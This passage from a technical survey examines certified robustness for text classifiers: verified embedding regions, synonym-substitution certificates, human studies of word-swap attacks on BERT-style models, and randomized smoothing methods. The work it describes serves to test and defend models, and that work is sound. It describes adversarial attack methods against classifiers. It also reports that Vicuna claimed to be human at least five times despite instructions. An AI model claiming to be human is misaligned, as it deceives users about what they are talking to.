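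Training against attacks helped far more than adding rewordings to the training data. Adding rewordings lowered Marabou's success rate on the Polyjuice regions from 61.57% to 38.22%. On R-U-A-Robot the effect was mixed, and adding character edits raised the proof rate for regions built from such edits from 4.88% to 8.49%.

Casadio and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that training succeeds because of the knowledge of rewordings. When the classifier was trained inside ordinary ε-balls, Marabou could verify 41.93% of the word-edit regions, about three points less than when it was trained inside those regions. The difference was larger on the Polyjuice regions, 66.22% against 82.24%.

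The share of regions proved also depends on the verifier. On the Polyjuice regions with the classifier trained on them, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41%, Marabou 82.24% and ERAN 57.36%. Marabou would settle every query given enough time, so it must have left at least 6% of these regions undecided. CORA, which also accepts zonotopes, proved 29.10% of the regions as boxes and 55.73% when it enclosed the same rewordings in zonotopes.

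ANTONIO also produced the safeNLP benchmark. A tool's score on it depends on how many boxes the tool settles and does not measure how many sentences those boxes contain.

### A rewording that changes the question

The quality of a region depends on how well the rewordings that shape it preserve the original meaning. For example, R-U-A-Robot contains the sentence "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". Vicuna's rephrasing was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which turns the opening remark into a question and drops the question about being human.

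Suppose ANTONIO uses this rewording to draw the region. The box runs from the smallest to the largest value of every coordinate, so it must contain the rewording's vector. Marabou may then prove that the classifier labels every point in the box an identity question. The proof would be correct, but the chatbot would tell a user that it is a machine when the user had only asked whether it enjoys conversation. The error is in the specification, because the region was supposed to contain only questions about identity.

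To measure embedding error, Casadio and colleagues generated rewordings of the negative sentences in the dataset and checked whether any fell inside a positive region. In the worst case, three regions contained such a rewording, which they report as 0.09% of all regions. Only 21.89% of the regions had a proof, so the share among proved regions is about 0.4%. One of these rewordings was "You a chump", from the original "Are you a chump?". They found none in the medical data.

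This test misses cases like Vicuna's question about conversation. The question rewords a positive sentence, so it keeps the positive label and counts towards generalisability instead of embedding error.

Such cases seem to be common. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to judge 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. Of 50 Vicuna rewordings from R-U-A-Robot, one annotator judged that 20% no longer deserved the positive label, and the other 24%. For character and word edits, the figures were 1% and 5%. Each R-U-A-Robot region contains about four Vicuna rewordings. If each independently has a 20% chance of no longer deserving the label, about 59% of the regions contain at least one such rewording.

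This estimate is rough because the annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed class, and some originals are probably harder to rephrase than others, which would concentrate the errors in fewer regions. But the true share would have to be far lower to match the reported embedding error.

As a remedy, Casadio and colleagues discard rewordings whose vectors point in a different direction from the original's. They measure this by cosine similarity,

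(v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖),

and keep a rewording if the result is above 0.6. With the smallest encoder, this removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of positive R-U-A-Robot sentences and raised the share of proved regions from 15.92% to 21.89%. However, the filter relies on the same encoder whose mistakes it should catch. If the encoder wrongly places a rewording close to the original, the filter keeps it.

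The generalisability figures from these later experiments should also be interpreted with care. The next table gives results for the smallest encoder, with regions built from character edits, word edits and Vicuna rewordings together. The last column includes only proved regions this time.

| Data | Training | Regions proved | Rewordings in proved regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
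| | Against attacks | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| | Against attacks, filtered rewordings | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical | Ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| | Against attacks | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| | Against attacks, filtered rewordings | 73.47% | 70.60% |

The two columns are almost equal, probably because the test rewordings are the same sentences that the program generated before filtering. The counts match exactly, at 44,013 for R-U-A-Robot and 15,530 for the medical data. If the sentences are the same, each unfiltered rewording lies in its own region by construction, and the last column mostly repeats verifiability. The 70.60% would then be weak evidence of how many unseen medical queries the proofs cover.

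Larger encoders did not help. With encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters instead of 22 million, Marabou verified at most 12% of the R-U-A-Robot regions and 25% of the medical ones. The larger encoders spread the rewordings much further apart, which made the boxes 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger.

### What the proof adds to the classifier

Even the smallest encoder has more than 5,000 times as many parameters as the verified classifier. Casadio and colleagues argue that verifiers may never catch up with the growth of language models, and that a small verified classifier can still make a large system safer. The classifier would check queries before they reach a chatbot's language model. Any it recognised as a question about identity or a request for medical advice would go to a simple program with fixed rules instead.

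When the classifier is used as a filter, missing a dangerous question is worse than raising a false alarm. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only regions of the positive class, and a proof rules out missed questions inside them. If a region also contains sentences from outside that class, the only result is false alarms. With verified regions of "safe" questions instead, a dangerous question could fall inside one and pass the filter.

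They also tested whether a language model could handle questions about its identity without a filter. They instructed Vicuna to give a fixed reply to any such question, and it did so for only 58% of those in the R-U-A-Robot test set. It claimed to be human at least five times. Vicuna is an early open chatbot, so this is weak evidence about current chatbots.

The case for a separate filter is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the filter needs a proof. An operator wants to know that the classifier recognises every reasonable rewording of a question. Every such rewording must therefore have an embedding in the region, and the classifier must give the right answer throughout it. The verifier proves only the second condition. Casadio and colleagues check the first by sampling, so the claim about sentences is an estimate even though the proof about vectors is deterministic.

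The proof also doesn't help with a query that has already arrived. The operator has to run the encoder to find out whether the query lies in a proved region. Running the small classifier on the resulting vector takes almost no extra time and classifies the query directly. Casadio and colleagues suggest using the proved regions together with the classifier, which can catch questions outside the regions. But the classifier already flags every vector in a proved region, so the combined filter would flag exactly the same queries as the classifier alone.

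Ordinary tests also show the benefits of training more usefully. On reworded R-U-A-Robot test questions, training against attacks raised the share of positive questions that the classifier recognised from 71.86% to 94.66%. It also produced more false alarms, lowering precision (the share of flagged queries that were really positive) from 94.77% to 81.25%. By comparison, only about a fifth of rewordings fell inside proved regions.

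Unlike these tests, a proof holds for every vector in the region, including those of sentences that an attacker selects after a long search. This matters if attackers have to stay inside the region. But a user who wants to get past the filter can choose any wording, and most rewordings in the R-U-A-Robot experiments fell outside the proved regions.

Failed proofs are also hard to interpret. When Marabou refutes a property, its counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence. Marabou's failure to verify 54.88% of the word-edit regions after training therefore does not show that the classifier fails on real questions.

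To turn the proof into a guarantee about sentences, a verifier would have to bound the encoder's output for every allowed rewording. The smallest encoder has six layers, as many as the largest transformer that Liu and colleagues verified. But their proofs cover only slight changes to one word's embedding, whereas a rewording can replace every word and change the sentence's length.

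## Do substitution lists contain the sentences people would write?

A proof over substitution lists covers strings of actual words, so it avoids the problem of covering vectors that correspond to no sentence. But people might never write those strings, and the lists may omit rewordings they would write. How informative the 74.2% certified accuracy that Jia and colleagues reached on film reviews is depends on how well the lists match what people would write.

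### How a list is made

Jia and colleagues take each word's eight nearest neighbours from counter-fitted vectors and drop any beyond a fixed distance. Ordinary word vectors place "good" close to "bad" because the two words appear in similar contexts, so counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart.

The language model then checks each remaining candidate w′ separately. The program replaces the original word, leaves everything else as it was, and looks at a window of six words on either side. It keeps w′ if

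log P(window with w′) ≥ log P(original window) − 5.

The filter therefore keeps a swap unless the swap lowers the passage's probability by a factor of more than e⁵ (about 148). The filter applies only at test time. During training, the network has to withstand all the neighbours, including those the filter would reject.

Jia and colleagues took this procedure from an attack that recomputed the neighbours after every swap, so a word could drift from its original meaning over several steps. They compute every list from the original text and allow one swap per position. This prevents drift and makes the list at each position independent of the choices made elsewhere, which allows IBP to put a separate box around each word.

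Attack programs build their lists in other ways. Some use WordNet, a database that groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each sense. Others hide a word and have a masked language model such as BERT predict replacements. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared four such programs in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Most of the four also require a minimum cosine similarity between the sentence vectors of the original and altered texts.

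| Attack | Candidates for each word | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None |
| BERT-Attack | 48 predictions from BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words changed |
| BAE | 50 predictions from BERT | Sentence similarity at least 0.936 |

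Few of these candidates are dictionary synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) classified the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced in news items. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms for the sense used in the text, 1.01 were synonyms for another sense, and 1.55 were different forms of the same word, such as another tense. The other 27 or so were none of these. BERT's predictions included even fewer synonyms for the right sense, 0.08 on average, along with 0.06 antonyms.

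WordNet lists have a different weakness, which is that they can include synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and its only synonym in that sense is "commend". WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" under another sense, to push for something. PWWS takes synonyms from every sense, and Chiang and Lee found that about 75% of its 26,600 swaps used a synonym for the wrong one.

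These figures probably understate the quality of the lists. A program chose the sense of each word, and its mistakes can cause a good swap to be counted as a wrong-sense one. WordNet also keeps many near-synonyms in separate sets, so some of the 27 leftover words may be acceptable to a reader. Jia and colleagues use only the eight nearest neighbours, which should be better on average than the nearest 30.

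### One sentence, two errors

Take the sentence "The acting is incredible and I can't wait till the DVD comes out." In a real review of a Jim Carrey film, the genetic attack that Jia and colleagues ran replaced "incredible" with "unthinkable" and "till" with "unless". If the lists allow the same swaps here, the perturbation set contains

"The acting is unthinkable and I can't wait unless the DVD comes out."

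Nobody would write this, and it is no longer clear that the writer liked the acting. Meanwhile, the set contains none of the following:

- "I can't wait till the DVD comes out, and the acting is incredible."
- "The acting is really incredible and I can't wait till the DVD comes out."
- "The acting is incredible. Counting the days until the DVD!"
- "You won't see better acting, and I can't wait till the DVD comes out."

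The set is too large in one way and too small in another, and the two errors have separate causes.

The set of sentences the lists allow is too large because the lists treat each word separately. The language-model filter tests one swap at a time, with the rest of the text unchanged. Suppose two nearby swaps each lower the log-probability by 4. Both pass the test, but if their effects add up, the sentence with both is about 3,000 times less probable than the original and would fail the same test. In the Carrey review, after several swaps, one passage reads "I figured it was unthinkable how the am it" (the original had a typing error, "the" for "they").

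A rule against bad combinations would help, but the perturbation set would no longer be one independent list per position. IBP's boxes would still contain the forbidden combinations, so the rule would not make its proofs easier. A verifier would have to track which words occur together, information of the kind that fast methods discard.

The set of sentences that substitution lists generate is too small because every sentence in it has the same number of words in the same order. The chatbot questions "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" ask for the same information, but they have six and four words, so no substitution list can turn one into the other. Longer lists would only add sentences with the same structure.

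### What each error does to a certificate

If the substitution lists allow a single garbled sentence that changes the classifier's answer, the classifier can't be certified, even if it handles every sensible rewording correctly.

Substitutions that change a sentence's meaning also affect what a network learns in certified training, which penalises it for reacting to any allowed swap. In the sample attacks that Jia and colleagues print, "worst" becomes "toughest", "bad" becomes "wicked" and "rarely funny" becomes "rarely hilarious". A show that is rarely hilarious may still be quite good, so a network that learns to ignore the difference loses information about the reviewer's opinion. Jia and colleagues mention noise from the substitutions as one possible reason why their certified network fits even its training reviews poorly.

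The proof covers only the sentences in the set, so the classifier could fail on every reordered or paraphrased review without any change to its certified accuracy. This makes missing sentences easy to overlook. Adding sentences to the set can only lower robust accuracy, so garbled sentences make the classifier look less reliable than it is on sensible swaps. Leaving out ordinary rewordings makes it look more reliable than it is on them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

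### What readers make of the swaps

Several studies have asked people to judge the output of attack programs. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested TextFooler and the genetic attack on which Jia and colleagues based theirs. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 texts on which the attack had succeeded and collected ten ratings per text. Raters saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree").

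Morris and colleagues also report that LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found new grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts. That figure may be too low, because when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into correct sentences, LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors.

Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge individual word swaps. For each attack, they showed 100 swaps as word pairs without context and another 100 within the surrounding text. Five people rated each swap in context on a seven-point scale for whether it preserved the meaning, and a swap counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

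Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues extrapolated from single swaps to whole texts. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change exactly i words, the estimated share of texts in which every swap is valid is

p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

With q = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and a text with three swaps has about a 1.4% chance. The formula assumes that swaps are independent, which Hauser and colleagues think makes the estimate too generous, since readers are probably less forgiving when a sentence contains several changes. Even with this assumption, they estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks are invalid.

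The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), showed 378 people original and altered reviews of at most 50 words, one at a time, and asked whether each was positive or negative. The participants chose the correct label for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts, which came from nine attacks. They suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the originals.

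Four of the attacks appear in both studies. The first two columns of figures come from Hauser and colleagues, and the last from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

| Attack | Valid single swaps, in context | Texts with only valid swaps (estimate) | Altered texts that readers label correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | just under 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
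| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but report very different figures. Almost none of TextFooler's texts preserve the meaning by the strict standard, yet readers recognise the sentiment nearly as often as in the originals. Sentiment is a coarse property, so changing "creepy guy" to "terrifying buddy" alters a review's meaning but leaves it obviously negative. The difference in standards may also explain why Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and the share of correct labels, while the formula of Hauser and colleagues predicts a steep fall.

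A certificate is a claim about the label, so the last column is more relevant. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested Jia and colleagues' version of the genetic attack, and readers labeled 84.2% of its texts correctly. If readers mislabel altered reviews as often as originals, about 6% of these texts changed sentiment. The same calculation gives 22% for all nine attacks together. Some of the errors must be guesses at texts that no longer made sense, in which case fewer texts changed sentiment.

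For sentiment, the substitution lists of Jia and colleagues seem to produce many awkward sentences but few with the opposite label. This conclusion is tentative because the test behind it used an attack that could change at most 20% of the words, whereas the certified set allows every word to change.

### From attack outputs to certified sets

The raters saw only texts that a classifier had mislabelled after the swaps, which are not a representative sample of the perturbation set. Attack programs search for swaps that change the classifier's output, and this favours words that differ in meaning from the original. Hauser and colleagues found that all four attacks tend to produce substitutes with low similarity to the words they replace. A typical entry on a substitution list is therefore probably better than the ratings suggest.

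A typical member of the set may still be worse, because it changes far more words than an attack does. The 20-word sentence has six choices per position, the original word and five substitutes. If one substitute in five is acceptable, then two of the six choices at each position are acceptable, and the share of sentences with only acceptable words is (2/6)²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion.

A proof has to cover all of these sentences, so it fails if even one of them fools the classifier. The texts that attacks find are a biased sample, but they are still informative about certificates because each one makes a proof impossible. If most of them are invalid, many inputs that a verifier cannot certify might be certifiable with better lists. The studies can't establish how many, because an attack stops at the first text that works, and the set may also contain a valid rewording that fools the classifier.

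Morris and colleagues provide some evidence by attacking BERT again under stricter rules. They asked people to rate word pairs and sentence pairs at different levels of similarity, then set the minimums at the levels where the average rater agreed that the meaning stayed the same. This raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also rejected any swap for which LanguageTool reported a new error.

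| Dataset | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (also sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Under the stricter rules, the attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The stricter word-similarity requirement mattered most. Removing it raised success on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the sentence rule raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar check raised it to 5.8%. The quality of the word lists therefore accounts for much of BERT's apparent fragility to synonyms. The remaining success rate of 5% to 15% is a lower bound on how often harmful swaps exist under the stricter rules, because the attack may miss some.

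The stricter rules also exclude good swaps. Hauser and colleagues point out that their raters accepted many substitutions with similarities below 0.9 and 0.98. Raising the threshold to exclude more bad swaps also excludes more good ones, and no threshold makes the lists cover rewordings that change the sentence's structure.

### Does a larger set only make the proof stronger?

One can object that unwanted sentences do no harm once a proof succeeds. If a classifier gives the same answer for every sentence in a set, it also gives that answer for the sensible ones. On this view, the 74.2% is a conservative figure, because Jia and colleagues certified their network against bad swaps as well as good ones.

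The argument is correct, and it covers the most common case, in which the additional sentences are clumsy or meaningless. A garbled sentence has no true label, so it does no harm if the classifier treats it like the original. The argument does not apply to inputs for which the proof fails, because a failure on the larger set does not show whether the proof would also fail on the sensible sentences alone.

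The argument also assumes that every additional sentence has the same true label as the original. If one has a different label, the certificate proves that the classifier gets that sentence wrong.

Entailment tasks show this most clearly, because they depend on exact meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from SNLI in which "Two bearded men sit side by side" entails "Two men are sitting down". Changing two words turns the second sentence into "Two women are standing down", which contradicts the first. The classifier labelled both pairs correctly with more than 99% confidence, but an attack program would count the changed label as an error. If the substitution lists allowed both swaps, a classifier could be certified on the original pair only if it mislabelled the altered one.

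Morris chose antonyms on purpose, and counter-fitted vectors are good at excluding them. Smaller differences in meaning are harder to exclude. In one review that Jia and colleagues print, the attack replaces "actors" with "protagonists". This hardly matters in a film review, but it would matter on SNLI. The premise "Three actors stand on a stage" implies "Three actors are standing" but not "Three protagonists are standing", because the actors may have minor parts.

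Nearest-neighbour lists are poorly suited to this task in general, because the distance between two words is the same in both directions, while implication works in only one. "A boy is running" implies "A child is running", but not the reverse. Any list that offers "boy" as a substitute for "child" can therefore make a correct "implies" label wrong. Jia and colleagues certify 72.7% of SNLI inputs with their best classifier, but this figure does not show how many of those certificates cover a sentence pair whose true label has changed.

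Chains of neighbours in the substitution lists also connect "good" with "terrible", which is why Jia and colleagues could not simply merge synonyms. If a classifier were robust at every possible text with respect to the unfiltered lists, its label could not change at any step of such a chain, so it would have to give "a good film" and "a terrible film" the same label. A useful classifier must therefore change its label somewhere along the chain, and no verifier, however good, can certify the texts on either side of that point. High certified accuracy is possible only because most real reviews are far from such points, or because the language-model filter breaks the chain.

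### Filters make mistakes too

Building a better filter to remove sentences whose meaning has changed is difficult, because measuring similarity of meaning is an unsolved problem and the usual filters are neural networks, which can also be fooled. Morris calls a text that fools the filter instead of the classifier a second-order adversarial example. The pair with the two women is an example, because a widely used sentence encoder rated the similarity of the original and altered versions at 0.93 out of 1. That score would pass TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 and narrowly miss BAE's threshold of 0.936.

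To find out how common such failures are, Morris attacked two similarity measures directly. His attack replaced at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity score above a threshold. He compared the results with an ordinary attack that used WordNet synonyms and the same measure as its filter. The ordinary attack succeeded more than twice as often at any threshold. Morris concludes that most published adversarial examples may be real errors by the classifier.

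This conclusion depends on counting every success of the ordinary attack as a real error, which probably counts too many. Chiang and Lee found that most of PWWS's WordNet swaps used the wrong sense of the word, and Morris's attack also draws on WordNet. It adds a language model that rejects improbable words but doesn't check their meaning.

Chiang and Lee tested the common filters on known kinds of word swaps. Similarity between word vectors distinguished synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing synonyms that matched the word's sense in the sentence from those that matched a different sense. Similarity was also higher between different forms of the same word than between true synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours swaps like "recommend" to "recommends", which are usually ungrammatical.

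Sentence encoders did worse, because replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even after the program had replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average score stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Chiang and Lee attribute this to training, in which most encoders never have to distinguish between sentences that share almost all their words. Morris notes that a single swap changes the vector of a long text less than that of a short one. A fixed threshold is therefore more lenient for long reviews.

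The details of a filter can matter as much as its threshold. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous version, not with the original, so many small steps can add up to a large change. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare each version with the original, its success rate on news items fell from 85% to 25%.

A filter's mistake produces one misleading example in an attack, but in a certificate it becomes part of the property being verified. If the filter allows a swap that changes the label, the verifier treats the swap as harmless, and no improvement to the verifier can correct this.

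### Defining the set by meaning

One could instead define robustness by meaning, and call a classifier semantically robust if it keeps its answer for every text that means the same as the original, whatever the text's length, word order or vocabulary. These texts would include the paraphrases missing from substitution lists, but not the nonsensical sentences that the lists allow.

Even this definition must be adjusted to the task. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. What a reworded text must preserve also depends on who rewords it and for what purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news must still convince its readers, so a version that fools the detector but reads like gibberish is no real threat. By contrast,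 someone who shares a pirated document may not care if it looks altered, because the people who download it know it is pirated.

The main difficulty is that nobody can specify all texts with a given meaning in a form that a verifier can use. A substitution list describes an enormous set briefly and exactly, but "every paraphrase of this review" is too inexact to verify against. Any program that decides what counts as a paraphrase is another fallible filter.

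Masked language models choose substitutes that suit the context, but these may not mean the same as the original word. In "The acting is ___", "terrible" fits as well as "incredible". Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers correctly labelled only 55% to 71% of the texts from the three attacks that use such models, where guessing would give 50%. Antonyms are rare in BERT's lists, at 0.06 per list of 30 words. But TextFooler changes about nine words in an average news item, and nine such lists would contain about 0.5 antonyms in total. Even one antonym is a problem for a proof, because the proof must cover every substitute in the lists.

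In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 method that hides some of the words in a text and has a large language model fill the gaps. They object that nobody checks the substitutes and that so many calls to the model are expensive. Their own method goes back to WordNet and word vectors, and adds a filter on whole sentences. It generates many altered versions of a text, converts them into vectors, groups the vectors into clusters and keeps only the largest cluster, on the assumption that versions with the original meaning end up close together.

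Checking whole sentences could remove bad combinations that a word-by-word filter misses. But the clusters depend on an encoder. The encoders Chiang and Lee tested place antonyms as close to the original as synonyms, and with such an encoder the largest cluster will contain both.

Wang and colleagues instead use the substitutes to generate random samples, from which they compute how many words an attacker may change. The resulting guarantee covers any replacement for those words, not just synonyms, so even a guarantee for a single word requires the classifier to give "a good film" and "a terrible film" the same label. The guarantee does not cover a review with one added word.

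## What does randomized smoothing give up to reach large models?

Deterministic verifiers follow a set of inputs through every layer of a network, and so far they have scaled to transformers with about nine million parameters. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, deriving its guarantee from votes on randomly altered copies of a text. Researchers have applied it to language models with up to 42 billion parameters.

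### Turning votes into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier. It randomly alters the text x many times, runs f on each copy and counts how often f returns each class. The probability that f assigns class c to a random copy is written p_c(x). The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the highest probability.

Now suppose an attacker replaces x with a similar text x′. Random alteration often turns both into exactly the same copy, and f must vote the same way on identical copies. Only the other copies can change their vote. If they make up a share Δ of all copies, then

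p_c(x′) ≥ p_c(x) − Δ.

If the right-hand side is above ½, class c keeps its majority and g gives the same answer for x′. The certified radius is the largest change for which this holds.

The argument does not depend on layers, attention or weights, so it is unaffected by the depth that makes interval bounds too loose to be useful. The classifier f can be a transformer or a commercial model that the program can only query over the internet.

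But because the program uses only f's votes, it must count every copy it cannot match as a vote against c. Ye and colleagues, whose method SAFER smooths by substituting synonyms, prove that their bound cannot be improved without more information about the model, because for any given vote on the original text, some classifier produces that vote and still behaves as badly as the bound allows.

### Hiding all but five words

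RanMASK is the easiest version to work through by hand. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) object that earlier certified defences assume the defender knows how the attacker generates synonyms. Their method hides randomly chosen words behind a placeholder, and its guarantee covers any replacement for a limited number of words.

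Suppose a text has n words and each copy keeps s of them. There are C(n, s) ways to choose the words to keep. If the attacker changes d words, C(n − d, s) of these choices avoid all the changed words, and the resulting copies are the same as before the attack. The share of copies that show at least one changed word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s).

There are 2,118,760 ways to choose which five words to keep from a 50-word text. If the attacker changes three words, 1,533,939 of those choices (72.4%) include none of the changed words, so Δ is 0.276. The winning class then needs a probability above 0.5 + 0.276 = 0.776.

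| Changed words | Copies that show at least one | Winning probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.600 |
| 2 | 19.2% | 0.692 |
| 3 | 27.6% | 0.776 |
| 4 | 35.3% | 0.853 |
| 5 | 42.3% | 0.923 |
| 6 | 48.7% | 0.987 |
| 7 | 54.6% | impossible |

If seven words change, more than half of the copies show at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote on the original text cannot guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

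The bound is probably pessimistic. *RobustMask* (2025), which applies masking to search rankings, assumes that a copy with only some of the attacker's words usually fails to fool the model. The certificate can't rely on this assumption, so it counts a copy as lost if even one changed word is visible.

Hiding more words raises the limit. If each copy keeps only two of the 50 words, the certificate can cover up to 14 changes, but the classifier then has to judge a text by two words. If each copy keeps half the words, the certificate can't cover any changes. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on the news items of AG News was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. At 90%, the median certificate covered five changed words.

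### From a sample to a probability

The program usually runs the model on a small sample of the 2,118,760 copies to find the likely winner, then on a larger, separate sample to estimate the winner's probability. It replaces the observed share of votes with a lower confidence limit, a value that the true probability exceeds with, say, 99.9% confidence.

The sample size can determine whether a prediction is certified. If the classifier labels 800 of 1,000 copies "positive", the 99.9% lower limit is about 0.76, which is too low to certify three changed words in the example. If it labels 8,000 of 10,000 "positive", the limit is about 0.79, which is high enough.

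Casadio and colleagues give 0.01% as a typical error probability for probabilistic verifiers, but the experiments on text described below allow 0.1%, 5% or 10% per input. At 10%, up to ten of 100 certificates could be false by chance alone.

### A shortcut that can break the proof

Some published certificates multiply Δ by a factor β, the probability that f votes for c on a copy of the original text in which at least one attacked position is visible. This refinement is valid in principle, because an attacker can only take away votes that c already had.

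However, β depends on the positions the attacker chooses, which the defender doesn't know. *MaskPure* sets β equal to p_c(x), following Zeng and colleagues. This is correct on average if the attacker picks positions at random, but real attackers look for the words that matter most.

For the same 50-word text, with a winning probability of 0.70 and three changed words, the shortcut gives 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.276 = 0.507, which is just enough for a certificate. But if the three words are "superb", "moving" and "unforgettable", and every copy showing one of them votes "positive", then β is 1. Replacing the words can then lower the winning probability to 0.424, so the certificate is false.

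No value of β helps if most words stay visible. With 40% of the words hidden, any one word appears in 60% of the copies, and changing that word could move the prediction on all of them away from c. Yet the figures in *MaskPure* show a median of one certified word for RanMASK at this rate, and one word for the paper's own method at a rate of 10%. If the rate is the share of words hidden, neither result can be a worst-case guarantee.

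### Synonyms at every position

The random alteration determines which attacks a certificate covers. SAFER certifies against synonym swaps at all positions at once. Each word has a substitution list, from which the attacker chooses, and a separate noise list, from which the program draws random replacements. Let q be the smallest share of a word's noise list that also appears on the noise list of one of its substitutes. Then

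Δ = 1 − q₁q₂ … qₙ.

If q is 0.99 for every word, Δ is 0.18 for a 20-word text but 0.87 for a 200-word one. So in a long review, nearly every word must have almost the same noise list as its substitutes.

SAFER does this by following chains of synonyms. If a group of linked words has at most 100 members, they all share one noise list, so a swap within the group doesn't change the vote. In larger groups, such as the one that links "good" with "terrible", SAFER limits each word's noise list to its 100 nearest neighbours in the group.

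Larger noise lists make predictions more stable but eventually less accurate. For a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, lists of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered text but only 65.6% certified accuracy. With 100 words the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%, and with 1,000 words they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%. Ye and colleagues reached 87.35% certified accuracy with BERT as the base classifier and lists of 100 words.

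### Added and missing words

The guarantees of RanMASK and SAFER don't cover a text that is even one word longer than the original. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random words instead of hiding them. Texts of different lengths can become identical after these deletions, so the method can certify against insertions, deletions and replacements.

Suppose the program deletes each word with probability ψ, and the attacker inserts one word. With probability ψ the program deletes the inserted word, and what remains is a random copy of the original. So

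p_c(x′) ≥ ψ · p_c(x),

and each further insertion contributes another factor of ψ. If ψ is 0.9, the certificate can cover at most six insertions, because 0.9⁷ is below ½.

Inserting one word turns "The acting is incredible and I can't wait till the DVD comes out" into "The acting is really incredible and …", a change that no substitution list contains. But swapping the sentence's two halves takes ten edits, and a certificate for ten edits would also have to cover sentences in which the attacker has replaced ten of the 13 words.

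*Text-CRS* (2023) instead permutes the sequence and adds noise to the embeddings. According to Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, its certificates cover reordering and small changes to the embeddings, but typically do not guarantee robustness to a given number of word edits. This brings back the embedding gap.

| Method | Random alteration | Changes covered | Changes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Swaps words for related ones | Listed synonyms, at every position | Unlisted words, insertions, deletions |
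| RanMASK | Hides most words | Any word, at a few positions | Insertions, deletions |
| Text-CRS | Permutes the sequence, adds noise to embeddings | Reordering, small movements in embedding space | Most word edits |
| AdaptDel | Deletes most words | A few insertions, deletions and replacements | Paraphrases that need many edits |

### When the certificate covers the wrong label

Methods that allow any replacement word avoid having to choose synonyms, and readers rejected many of the usual ones. However, the certificates from these methods also cover replacements that reverse the meaning, as with CluCERT. Allowing insertions has the same effect, because one added word turns "The acting is incredible" into "The acting is not incredible".

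Longer texts are affected less, because the evidence for the label is spread over many words. Replacing one "great" in a 200-word rave review doesn't make it negative. This may explain why certified radii tend to be larger on news items than on single sentences from film reviews. Spread-out evidence also lets a classifier remain accurate with 90% of the words hidden. But if only one word in a 50-word text reveals the class, and each copy keeps five words, then nine out of ten copies hide that word.

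For the same reason, the number of texts a certificate covers can be misleading. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that their method enlarged the median certified set by up to 30 orders of magnitude. But with 50,000 possible tokens, each additional replacement in a 200-token text multiplies the number of variants by several million, so about five more edits are enough to explain the increase. Most of the added texts are gibberish. The researchers acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning.

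### Smoothing and interval bounds on the same lists

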